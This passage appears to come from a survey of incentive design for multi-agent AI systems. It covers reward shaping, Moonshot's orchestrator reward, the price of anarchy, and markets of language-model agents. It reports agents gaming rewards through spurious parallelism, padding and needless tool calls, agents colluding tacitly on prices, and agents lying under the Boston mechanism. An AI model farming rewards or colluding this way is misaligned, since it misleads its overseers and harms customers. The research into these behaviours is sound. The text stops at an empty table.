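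| Outcome | Reward from the game | Good potential | Bad potential | Fixed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky route, actions match | 10 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 | 10 |
| Risky route, actions don't match | −10 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Safe route | 9 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Both potentials add −5 to every outcome, so they can't change the ranking. The fixed payments do change it, because failing to match now earns 30 in total, while matching earns 20.

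Each group played 100,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. Without bonuses, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time. With the good potential, they ended up matching 100% of the time, and after 2,000 rounds they were already more likely to match than the agents without bonuses ever became. With the bad potential, they always settled on the equilibrium of playing safe instead of matching. They reached it after about 10,000 rounds, while agents without bonuses took 29,000 rounds to settle. With fixed bonuses, the agents consistently failed to match, which is the one result that the theorem rules out for potential-based bonuses.

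The bad potential probably worked by making failed matches look attractive at first. The agents then lost points on the risky route, and the first agent learned to avoid it before they had discovered how to match. In this game the team loses only 1 point through this mistake, getting 9 instead of 10. The theorem would still hold if the safe route gave 1, so knowing that the equilibria are preserved is not enough to work out how much a team might lose.

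The same effect makes shaping useful for choosing between equilibria. In the parcel example, giving both robots their difference rewards left two stable pairings, worth 77 and 60. A potential that is higher when A is on the road to Y would make the better pairing more likely, without a dispatcher having to order it. But shaping can't fix a badly chosen local reward. If each robot is rewarded only for its own result, the pairing worth 60 is the only equilibrium, and no potential can make the pairing worth 77 stable.

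Shaping one agent's rewards may be enough to change how a whole team behaves. Devlin and Kudenko describe an earlier experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. One shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with higher average rewards. A designer who controls only part of a team can use this effect to improve the team's results. But a developer who adjusts one agent's bonuses to speed up its learning can also move the whole team to a worse equilibrium, even if the bonuses have the correct form.

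*An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested the method in a harder setting, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball. The bonuses encouraged players to stay away from teammates or take on particular roles. Again, shaping could shorten the learning time and change how well the group played in the end. The original proofs assume that potentials stay fixed during learning, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended them to potentials that change.

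### The reward that trained Kimi's orchestrator

The clearest published example of reward shaping for a team of language models is the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The company trained only the orchestrator and left the subagents unchanged. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did its job, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed. The orchestrator's reward for a run is

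r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish.

The first term scores the final answer. The second rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and the third rewards it for the share of subtasks they finish. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two bonuses count, and Moonshot reduces both weights to zero over the course of training.

Suppose an orchestrator earns a bonus of 0.2 for starting subagents and another of 0.2 times the share of subtasks finished. Early in training, it is still bad at dividing work, so it gets more answers right when it works alone.

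| What the orchestrator does | Answer only | With the parallelism bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Starts subagents that achieve nothing, and does the work itself | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hands out trivial subtasks, and does the work itself | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Divides the work properly, with 90% of subtasks finished | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

If the reward depends only on the answer, working alone scores best, so the orchestrator stops delegating ("serial collapse") and never gets the practice it needs to divide work well. The parallelism bonus rewards starting subagents, but the orchestrator can also earn it by starting agents that do nothing useful, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". With the bonus for finished subtasks added, dividing the work properly scores higher than starting idle subagents, but in this example creating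 trivial subtasks scores higher than either.

Moonshot's training has two other features that make trivial subtasks less attractive. The first is a limit on what the report calls critical steps. In each stage of a run, these are the orchestrator's steps plus the steps of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 12, 5 and 4 steps, the stage counts as 13. Dividing the same work into three parts of 7 reduces the count to 8. Adding a fourth subagent with a one-step job leaves it at 8, so the extra subagent neither helps the orchestrator stay within the limit nor counts against it, though the principal still pays for the computing.

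The second is the choice of training problems. Moonshot wrote prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to use subagents. If working alone succeeds only 20% of the time on such problems, the third row of the table falls to 0.60 and proper division scores much higher.

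Reducing the bonus weights to zero removes any remaining incentive to farm bonuses, because the orchestrator is then rewarded only for the answer. If it can score 0.75 by dividing the work and 0.60 alone, it has a good reason to keep dividing. But if the bonuses fade before it has learned to divide work well, working alone becomes the best choice again. The timing therefore matters a lot, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that Moonshot hasn't published it. The survey found no method that sets the timing by measuring the orchestrator's progress.

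Potential-based bonuses would have avoided the risk of farming, but they would have had no effect here. Moonshot's method gives each complete run one total score and compares it with the average for other runs on the same problem. Potential-based bonuses add the same amount to every run from the same starting point, so they would cancel out in the comparison. With this kind of training, a bonus can guide the orchestrator only by favouring some runs over others, so it can also mislead the orchestrator by favouring the wrong ones.

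The survey describes the parallelism bonus as a reward for a real speedup over doing the work in sequence, but *Kimi K2.5* calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating subagents. The report is probably the more reliable source on its own system. The difference matters because a reward for creating subagents is much easier to game than a reward for saving time.

Moonshot's swarm now runs on a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters, introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026). The product's help page, *Agent Swarm*, still describes the same training method, with frozen subagents and a reward for the quality of the result, "true parallelism" and finished subtasks. The basic design therefore seems to have stayed the same as the swarm grew from 100 subagents to 300. The page doesn't mention reducing the reward weights during training, so it is unclear whether Moonshot still does this.

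It is also hard to judge how well the reward works. In training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together, which is encouraging because useless subagents wouldn't improve accuracy. But the survey notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail, including on tests that remove one component at a time, for outsiders to reproduce the method. On SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gao and colleagues gave it an average score of 32.81, far behind GPT-5.4. This could be a lasting effect of a reward for starting subagents, but it could equally reflect differences between the underlying models or the switch to subagents that Kimi hadn't trained with.

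An orchestrator trained this way controls the subagents from the top down, but it learned how to direct them from a shaped reward. The incentive problem therefore remains under central control, but it moves into the one agent whose habits affect all the others. The frozen subagents can't learn to compensate for those habits.

### How agent teams collect rewards without doing the work

Spurious parallelism is one of several ways that teams can exploit their rewards. The survey covers the main ones and the remedies researchers have tried, but not how often such exploits occur. Few measurements have been published. In one of them, the Shapley-based training described earlier slightly reduced the share of harmful workers.

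A cap can limit how much an orchestrator earns from useless parallel calls. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains an orchestrator called ParaManager with rewards for correct answers, correct formatting, variety and efficiency. Part of the variety reward depends on whether the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold, so calls beyond it earn nothing more. ParaManager could still make just enough needless calls to reach the threshold. It could also add needless rounds to raise its formatting reward, which is an average over rounds. If one of two rounds were badly formatted, adding two well-formatted rounds that achieve nothing would raise this reward from 0.5 to 0.75. The efficiency reward discourages this because it takes length into account.

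When a judge scores each message separately, agents can write longer or more frequent messages to get more chances at credit. One remedy in the survey, Debate-as-Reward, rewards agents for resolving a disagreement rather than for what they write along the way. The survey also describes a related problem in which an orchestrator combining results copies a subagent's summary word for word into its own record, which can look like progress but adds no information.

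The best measurement of padding comes from a single model's reasoning. Moonshot trained an earlier model, K2 Thinking, with Toggle, a method that alternates between two phases. In one, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a length budget, though the budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other, the model may use its full allowance. Toggle shortened the model's output by 25 to 30% with little effect on benchmark scores, so at least a quarter of its earlier output was unnecessary on those benchmarks. The model also repeated checks and mechanical calculations much less often. Moonshot alternates the phases because models trained under a permanent budget kept their reasoning short even when a harder problem needed more.

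*Needless tool calls* are a predictable result of rewarding successful calls. The Shapley-based method, for example, gives a bonus for valid calls, and an agent can earn that kind of bonus by looking up a fact it already has. According to the survey, the training methods MATPO and Agent Lightning avoid this by tying the reward for a tool call to the success of the whole task.

Penalties need similar care. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training with tool-call penalties of up to 0.3 points. In training for search and tool use, these penalties apply only to runs with a correct answer, probably because a model that usually fails could otherwise raise its score by not using tools. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct run scores at least 0.7 after the penalty, which is still more than a failed run earns. In training for office-type "knowledge work",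 the penalties apply to all runs.

Drifting judges are harder to deal with because the drift can go unnoticed. If a language model scores the work of a closely related model, both may come to favour the same mistakes. The scores then rise while the work gets no better, and nothing in the training data shows the difference. For open-ended tasks, *Kimi K2.5* describes using several alternative scoring guides so that the model can't adapt to just one. This makes it harder to exploit the wording of a single guide, but it doesn't help if the judge misreads the work itself. Moonshot also had Kimi K2 check answers to some visual puzzles while training K2.5, which it built on the K2 base model. The survey warns about this kind of close relationship, but the relationship alone doesn't prove that drift occurred.

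An outside check is a stronger remedy where one exists. CriticLean, another method in the survey, uses the proof checker Lean to train a judge of mathematical statements. Lean accepts or rejects a formal statement by fixed rules, but no such checker exists for a market report or a travel plan.

Each of these remedies adds a rule or term to the reward, which agents may also exploit. The survey notes that reported gains tend to be smaller for methods with many extra rewards than for methods with few, and suggests gaming as a possible reason. It offers this only as a hypothesis because the methods used different tests and baselines.

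### Paying for what can be measured

An agent can also neglect part of its job without faking anything. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Stronger pay for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest, because time spent on them now means giving up more pay. If an important task is very hard to measure, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their students' test scores could neglect things that tests don't capture, such as creative thinking.

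Language-model agents have limited steps and context. Suppose a subagent has 10 steps to compile a list of board members, and can find one name or check one name per step. A checked name is worth 3 to the principal, and an unchecked name is worth −1 because some will be wrong. If the subagent uses 5 steps to find names and 5 to check them, it produces 5 checked names worth 15 in total. With a bonus for every name found, it uses all 10 steps to search and produces 10 unchecked names worth −10. The bonus doubles the measured output but leaves the principal worse off, even though the subagent doesn't invent names or waste steps on padding.

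Moonshot's limit on critical steps has a similar gap. It restricts how long a run takes, but not how much computing the subagents use in total. Moonshot says its swarm finishes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent but uses significantly more of a customer's credits. That may be a good trade for someone in a hurry, but the limit gives the orchestrator no reason to find an equally fast plan that uses less computing.

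The argument for a flat wage depends on the worker making some effort without a bonus, so it applies only partly to autonomous agents. An instruction-trained language model will usually do some useful checking that nobody rewards, and strong bonuses can displace it. A robot that learns from scratch has no such habits and would learn neither task without a reward.

Holmström and Milgrom's other remedies change the job instead of the pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. A principal could likewise give one subagent a bonus for each name and have another, without that bonus, check the names. The employer can also restrict what workers may do. If a gate rejects unchecked names before they count towards the bonus, the subagent's best plan is again to find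 5 names and check all 5. Both remedies, allocating tasks and adding a constraint, are top-down decisions, and they fix a problem that changing the size of the bonus for names could not.

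## Why can well-rewarded agents still produce bad joint outcomes?

A group of agents can do badly even when each agent's reward exactly matches its owner's wishes. A delivery company wants its vehicle to arrive early, and a shop wants its pricing agent to make a profit, but a road full of such vehicles jams, and two such shops may stop competing. The result depends on the rules that govern how the agents interact, such as who pays for a delay, how a team divides its earnings and what rivals can see about each other. These rules matter most when the agents belong to different owners, because a designer then can't simply change the agents' rewards.

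### Two routes and a toll

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed a choice between two roads in 1920. Many agents travel between the same two places. One route always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of agents using it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do.

The second route never takes longer than the first, so an agent that cares only about its own time takes it. When all the agents do this, x rises to 1 and the average travel time is one hour. If they split evenly, half would need an hour and half would need 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. That is the lowest possible average, because the average time in hours is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2. But an even split isn't an equilibrium, because any agent on the slow route could save half an hour by switching.

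An agent that switches to the second route ignores the delay it causes. It slows each of the others there very slightly, and those small delays add up to x. At the best split, half the agents use the second route and this delay is 1/2, so a toll of 1/2 makes an agent take it into account. Travel time plus toll on the second route is then 1, the same as on the first route, so no agent gains by switching. The toll works like a difference reward, which also makes an agent account for its effect on the others.

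The designer has to set the toll correctly. A toll of 1 would empty the second route and bring the average travel cost back to 1. Even with the right toll, every agent bears a cost of 1, either in time or in time plus toll. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which averages 1/4 per agent, so the agents benefit only if the designer returns it to them.

The *price of anarchy* is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Here, where cost means average delay, it is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this ratio in 1999, and Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in road networks where the delay on each road increases linearly with traffic. The ratio can be much higher when congestion sets in suddenly. For example, if the delay on the second route is x¹⁰, the average delay is still 1 at equilibrium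 but about 0.28 with the best split, so the ratio is about 3.5.

For scores where higher is better, the price of anarchy is the best possible score divided by the worst equilibrium's score. When the two parcel robots minimise their own minutes, it is 77/29, or about 2.7. Rewarding each robot for its own result lowers it to 77/60, or about 1.3. Difference rewards make the pairing scoring 77 an equilibrium, but the pairing scoring 60 remains one too, so the ratio stays the same if the robots don't choose at random. The ratio measures how bad a stable outcome can be, so it can't show improvements in the outcomes that agents are likely to reach.

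### When a team shares its earnings

Agents can also ignore the good they do for others. Suppose ten agents split their earnings equally, and effort costs an agent 1 and brings the team 5. The agent's share of that 5 is only 0.5, so it does better by free-riding, or making no effort, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, they earn nothing, even though each would be 4 better off if they all worked, receiving 5 for an effort of 1.

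Splitting the reward differently wouldn't help. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström proved that if payments depend only on the joint result and always add up to it, no sharing rule makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. In the example, the team earns 50 when everyone works and 45 when one agent stops, but nobody can tell from the total who stopped. To deter every agent from stopping, each agent's pay must therefore fall by at least 1 when the total falls to 45. Across ten agents, those cuts come to at least 10, but payments that add up to the team's earnings can fall by only 5.

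The solution is to break the budget balance by letting an outsider keep part of the money when the result falls short. For example, a principal could pay each agent 5 if the team earns 50 and nothing otherwise. An agent that stops working then saves 1 and loses 5. But this scheme is fragile. If each agent's work fails by accident one time in five, the team reaches 50 only about 11% of the time, so each agent's expected payment is 0.54, less than the 1 its effort costs. And once one agent stops, the others have no reason to continue.

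A more robust scheme pays every agent the team's entire earnings minus a fixed fee of 45. Working then raises an agent's pay by the full 5, whatever the others do, and when everyone works the payments still add up to 50. However, if three agents fail, the team earns 35 and each agent owes 10, so few people would sign such a contract.

AI agents in training can owe reward points without anyone losing money. Training every agent on G is the same scheme without the fee, which wouldn't affect an agent's choices anyway because it is fixed. Holmström's theorem therefore rarely limits a developer who trains a whole team. It applies when each agent alone bears the burden of its effort, the rewards must add up to the joint earnings, and nobody can measure individual effort.

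Charging agents for compute can bring back free-riding. If each agent's reward is a tenth of the team's earnings, minus the full cost of its own tokens, an agent that spends 1 to earn the team 5 again gains only 0.5. Without the token charge, dividing by ten would be harmless. The developer can keep the charge and avoid free-riding by dividing the costs too. If each agent receives a tenth of the team's earnings net of everyone's compute costs, the same effort is worth (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4 to it.

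That fix requires measuring everyone's compute, which is much harder when agents from ten companies split a real payment, because each company pays its own computing bill and could misreport it to the others. An agent trained on a shared reward can also do nothing because it can't tell that its effort helps, but that is a credit-assignment problem, which breaking the budget wouldn't solve.

### Sellers that stop competing

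A marketplace relies on competition to keep prices down, but each seller's agent earns more if competition weakens. Economists have long worried that pricing programs might learn to avoid competing. The classic evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method where a program learns by trial and error how much each price is worth in each situation. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again.

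Sceptics doubted that this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested agents that don't need such training. They put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used, and told each to maximise its owner's long-run profit. The agents set prices for 300 rounds. They could see both sellers' past prices and leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't message each other.

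Each product costs 1 to supply. In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93. The market's demand formula gives these profits per round.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

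In a single round, A gains 7.5 by undercutting B. If B then returns its price to 1.47 permanently, A loses about 11.4 in every later round. An agent that expects this response and cares about future profit will keep its price high. High prices can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game even though they aren't one in a single round.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, and their combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The other pointed out that lower prices usually lead to more sales, and prices were lower than with the first prompt. Agents given the first prompt also knew this when asked, so the wording probably changed what they paid attention to.

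The agents' notes suggest that they were trying to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this aim affected prices, the researchers restarted runs from earlier points, with an agent's notes replaced by a warning about price wars. Prices rose substantially. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

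The size of the effect depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that had produced the higher prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose quantities of several goods.

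*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, where sellers offer identical products and the cheaper seller gets every customer. In this market, most standard learning programs ended up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that set a price every round, with full records of both sellers' prices, could still keep prices high. Against a simple program that raised its price after every sale, such an agent matched each increase until both reached the maximum price in round 21.

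But agents in the same market drove prices down to near the competitive level when they worked from summaries of their own results and chose a range of prices for 25 rounds at a time. So examining the model and its prompt isn't enough to predict whether an agent will compete.

### Sellers that compete themselves out of business

The same profit motive can push prices too low. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that bought stock in advance, paid daily overheads and closed permanently if they ran out of cash. Each customer checked a few firms and bought from the cheapest.

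When customers checked three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt within a simulated year. The survivors then raised prices to more than three times the unit cost, so customers lost out too. All the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived and charged about twice the unit cost. These figures are imprecise because each comes from three runs, but the market's rules were the same for all three models.

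Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. This helped when customers checked only one firm, but when they checked all five, more than 65% of firms still failed, even if every firm had the instruction. Training a small model to stabilise the market worked better. The model kept prices near twice the unit cost, and 68% of its untrained competitors survived, compared with none before training.

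They call this quality "economic alignment" and measure it with a score that combines stability, fraud resistance, market survival and profit. The score doesn't directly penalise high prices, so a stable cartel could do well on three of its four parts. A principal who represents customers would need a different measure.

### Do language models follow the rules as theory predicts?

Mechanism design usually assumes that agents understand the rules and respond in their own interest, but people often don't. Matching job seekers with employers is a good test of this assumption because researchers know which rules make honesty the best strategy.

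In *deferred acceptance*, each applicant ranks the employers, and a central program sends each application to the applicant's top choice. Each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the others, whose applications go to their next choices. If a better applicant arrives later, the employer drops the one it was holding. The process ends when there are no more rejections. Because every place stays open until the end, applicants lose nothing by listing their true favourites first. Under the *Boston mechanism*, acceptances are final immediately. An applicant who is rejected by a popular first choice may find that their second choice is already taken, so applicants can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

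Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, comparing matching rules with free negotiation over 100 trials per setting. A match is stable if no applicant and employer both prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance gave stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the figure never exceeded 60%. Letting applicants choose whom to talk to helped, and worked almost perfectly in a few settings, but was usually less reliable than deferred acceptance.

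The language models were also more honest than people in earlier experiments.

| Mechanism | Is honesty always a best strategy? | Honest language models | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| A variant that gives applicants better matches | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Applicants choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparisons, because the models received the same instructions and preferences as the human subjects. The third combines experiments with different instructions. Overall, the models came closer than people to behaving as the designers intended, but this also means they exploited bad rules. They often lied under the Boston mechanism, and those that lied often got better matches.

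However, under a trading mechanism where honesty is also always a best strategy, Gemini's honesty rate was mostly only 70% to 90%. Taken together, the two models were slightly less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described school admissions, although the underlying problem was the same. The models sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither, so they may have relied partly on published theory. They might be less honest under a newly invented mechanism.

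Language models did worse when they had to find and compare offers themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) created a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and placed orders. When customers' agents automatically received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But when the agents ran their own searches, longer lists of results led to worse choices, even though a careful shopper could have ignored the extra options and lost nothing. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

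In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. A business would therefore gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may favor the first offer less. A designer can also remove the advantage of being first with a rule that holds back all offers until a deadline.

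### Making overpricing expensive

The idea behind Pigou's toll can be applied to sellers by charging them for the harm they cause. Garra tested this with a simulated regulator that reduced a seller's profit according to how far it had overcharged and how likely the regulator was to notice. The agents saw only their lower profits, and their notes showed no clear sign that they had realised why. Garra compared this charge with a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, and with adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level.

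The table shows results for the prompt that produced the higher prices. On the index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Rule | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Charge for overpricing | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The charge took less than 5% of gross profit on average near the end of the runs, but it brought prices close to the competitive level. The charge grows with the overpricing, which is important because in the economic model that Garra adapted, a fixed fine has no effect on a cartel's long-run price. The fine is the same whatever price the cartel sets. The third seller had the largest effect, though part of that effect comes from ordinary competition. The ranking of the interventions is tentative because there were only seven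 runs per condition and one model.

This kind of charge also requires a good estimate of the competitive price. Garra could calculate that price because the experiment used a known demand formula. A real marketplace would have to infer it from sales. A central planner could also learn suitable charges by trial and error.

### Limiting what agents can see

The sellers in the experiment by Fish and colleagues couldn't send each other messages and could respond to each other only through prices, so banning messages would not have prevented collusion. Bichler and colleagues therefore changed what the agents could see. Hiding the competitor's prices and replacing full records with summaries lowered prices more than any other single change. Having agents choose a range of prices instead of a single price made little difference by itself.

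The agents' written reasoning also changed. When they could see full records and competitors' prices, 96% to 99% of their explanations discussed how the competitor might respond, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw only summaries and competitors' prices were hidden. Each version ran five times and results varied a lot, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a job market in which language-model workers bid for tasks. Showing the workers the previous round's winning prices led them to undercut one another, which lowered prices, and to spend less time training to improve their skills.

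An agent that can see a competitor's price can use it both to undercut the competitor and to decide whether to retaliate. Retaliation is easier to direct at a particular seller when there are only two, which probably explains why visible prices supported collusion in the two-seller market and competition in the other. A designer deciding what agents can see should therefore test that choice with a realistic number of competitors.

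### Reputation and fake identities

Reputation gives an agent a reason to do good work even when a customer can't judge the quality beforehand, unless the agent can easily get a new identity. Karten and colleagues simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers, some of them secretly run by one fraudster who sold poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When a fake seller's rating fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fraudster replaced that seller with a new one rated 0.8.

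Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while fake sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. The fraudster took less than 5% of revenue with three fake sellers and 10% to 17% with nine. Buyers also became more cautious and made fewer purchases, which hurt honest trade.

With six fake sellers, telling buyers to compare each listing's price, description and rating reduced the fraudster's share by about 30%. A lower starting rating or a fee for each new identity would address the cause more directly, but would also make it harder for honest newcomers to start.

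Reputation can also concentrate work among a few agents. A software agent can run many copies of itself, so the agent with the best rating can take far more jobs than a person could. Chiu and colleagues simulated this with agents that chose at random, and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types and a separate reputation for each, because different agents could lead in different types of job.

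Reputation was also a weaker incentive than direct payment for quality. When workers received a flat fee, good work helped them only by improving their chances of getting later jobs. Linking pay to quality led them to train more and improved the market's overall results.

### Letting agents reward each other

Agents can also set incentives for one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues let each agent reward others as well as act. An agent learns which rewards to give by estimating how they will change what the recipients learn and how that change will affect its own results.

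In one test game, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent that pulls it loses 1. If each agent cares only about its own result, nobody wants to pull the lever. If the agent at the door gives the other one 2, the first keeps 8 and the second gains 1 overall, so both are better off. The agents learned to divide the work this way without a designer setting the amount. They also learned to cooperate in a harder game, where some had to clean a river so that apples would grow for everyone.

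Unlike a toll, this method doesn't require a central party to know the cost of pulling the lever. But an agent has to predict how others will learn, which is difficult in large groups. The recipients must also learn from rewards, so the method can't directly steer language models whose training has finished. Those models could respond to a payment only if their instructions gave them a reason to value it.

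A promised reward also works only if the recipient trusts the promise. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree to binding contracts that transfer rewards under stated conditions. They proved that with a sufficiently wide choice of contracts, agents that can see the full state of the game reach the best joint outcome in every equilibrium of a standard type. The best outcome for the contracting agents may still be bad for everyone else. For example, two sellers could use such a contract to keep their prices high.

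## Can a market among agents replace the orchestrator?

An orchestrator must learn which agent is good at what, choose the order of the steps and work out afterwards whose work helped. In principle, prices could do much of this. Smith's Contract Net already uses bids, but no payments. Payments can make honest bidding worthwhile for agents with different owners and pass part of the final reward back to the agents that did the early steps. In 2026, several research groups tested such markets with language models. The agents' bids determined who acted next, but the designers and a few central programs still did much of an orchestrator's job.

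### Payments that reward honest reports

Suppose the two delivery robots belong to different owners, and only the owner of each robot knows how long it takes. A minute still costs 1, and a delivered parcel is still worth 50 to the principal. If the dispatcher reimburses the owners for the time they report, A's owner can claim 25 minutes for parcel Y instead of the actual 12. Sending A to Y still looks like the best plan, and the owner keeps the extra 13.

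The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, removes the gain from lying. The dispatcher picks the allocation with the highest G according to the reports, then makes this payment to each robot:

payment = (value delivered − the other robots' reported costs) − (the highest G possible without this robot).

With honest reports, the dispatcher sends A to Y and B to X, which scores 77. The value delivered minus B's 11 minutes is 100 − 11 = 89. Without A, the best plan would send B to X for a G of 39, so A receives 89 − 39 = 50 and has 38 left after subtracting its 12 minutes. The same calculation gives B (100 − 12) − 40 = 48, which leaves 37 after subtracting its 11 minutes.

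If A claims that Y would take it 40 minutes, the better pairing appears to score only 49, so the dispatcher sends A to X and B to Y. A receives (100 − 30) − 39 = 31, spends 10 minutes on the trip and ends with 21 instead of 38. A smaller lie, such as claiming 20 minutes for Y, gains nothing either. The allocation is the same as under an honest report, and so is the payment, because A's own report isn't used to calculate it. A's report can change only the allocation, and A does best when the dispatcher chooses the allocation that is really best. This holds whatever B reports.

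The payments resemble difference rewards, except that the dispatcher replans when it removes a robot. B's difference reward in this pairing was 39, because that calculation left A on parcel Y when it removed B. Under the VCG rule, A would switch to X, so B's contribution falls to 37. The dispatcher also chooses the pairing, so the robots can't settle on the one worth 60. VCG therefore combines bottom-up incentives with a fully central calculation, which the dispatcher has to repeat once for each robot it leaves out. Paying for honesty can also be expensive. The payments here add up to 98, so the principal keeps only 2 of the 77. If one organisation owns everything, the payments are only internal transfers.

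When only one item is for sale, the VCG rule becomes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a turn to act is worth 10 to an agent. If the best rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins the turn at a profit of 3, and any bid below 7 forgoes that profit. If the best rival bid is 12, winning would lose the agent 2. Bidding exactly 10 is right in both cases, so the agent doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do.

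### Agents that misjudge their own ability

A language model's honest report can still be wrong, because the model has to predict whether it can do a job that it hasn't started. Hayek's case for prices assumes that the people on the spot know their own circumstances, and VCG makes the same assumption about robots and their travel times.

The potential gain from good predictions is large. Suppose a finished task is worth $20. A cheap agent costs $1 per attempt and can do half of all tasks, while a better one costs $5 per attempt and can do 80% of them, independently of the first. Always using the better agent earns $11 per task on average, and running both at once earns $12. If each agent knew in advance which tasks it could do, the cheap one would take those it could do, the better one would take the rest of those it could do, and neither would attempt the remaining 10%. The average would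 rise to $15.50. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) prove more generally in *MarketBench* that with perfect self-knowledge such a market never does worse than these fixed rules.

They then measured how much self-knowledge models have. Six models from 2025 read 93 real programming problems and, before trying each one, estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would need. Fradkin and Krishnan turned each estimate into a break-even price,

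(token cost + $2 × chance of failure) / chance of success,

where $2 is a penalty for failing. In a simulated auction, the model got the job if its break-even price was below a price drawn at random between $0 and $1.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
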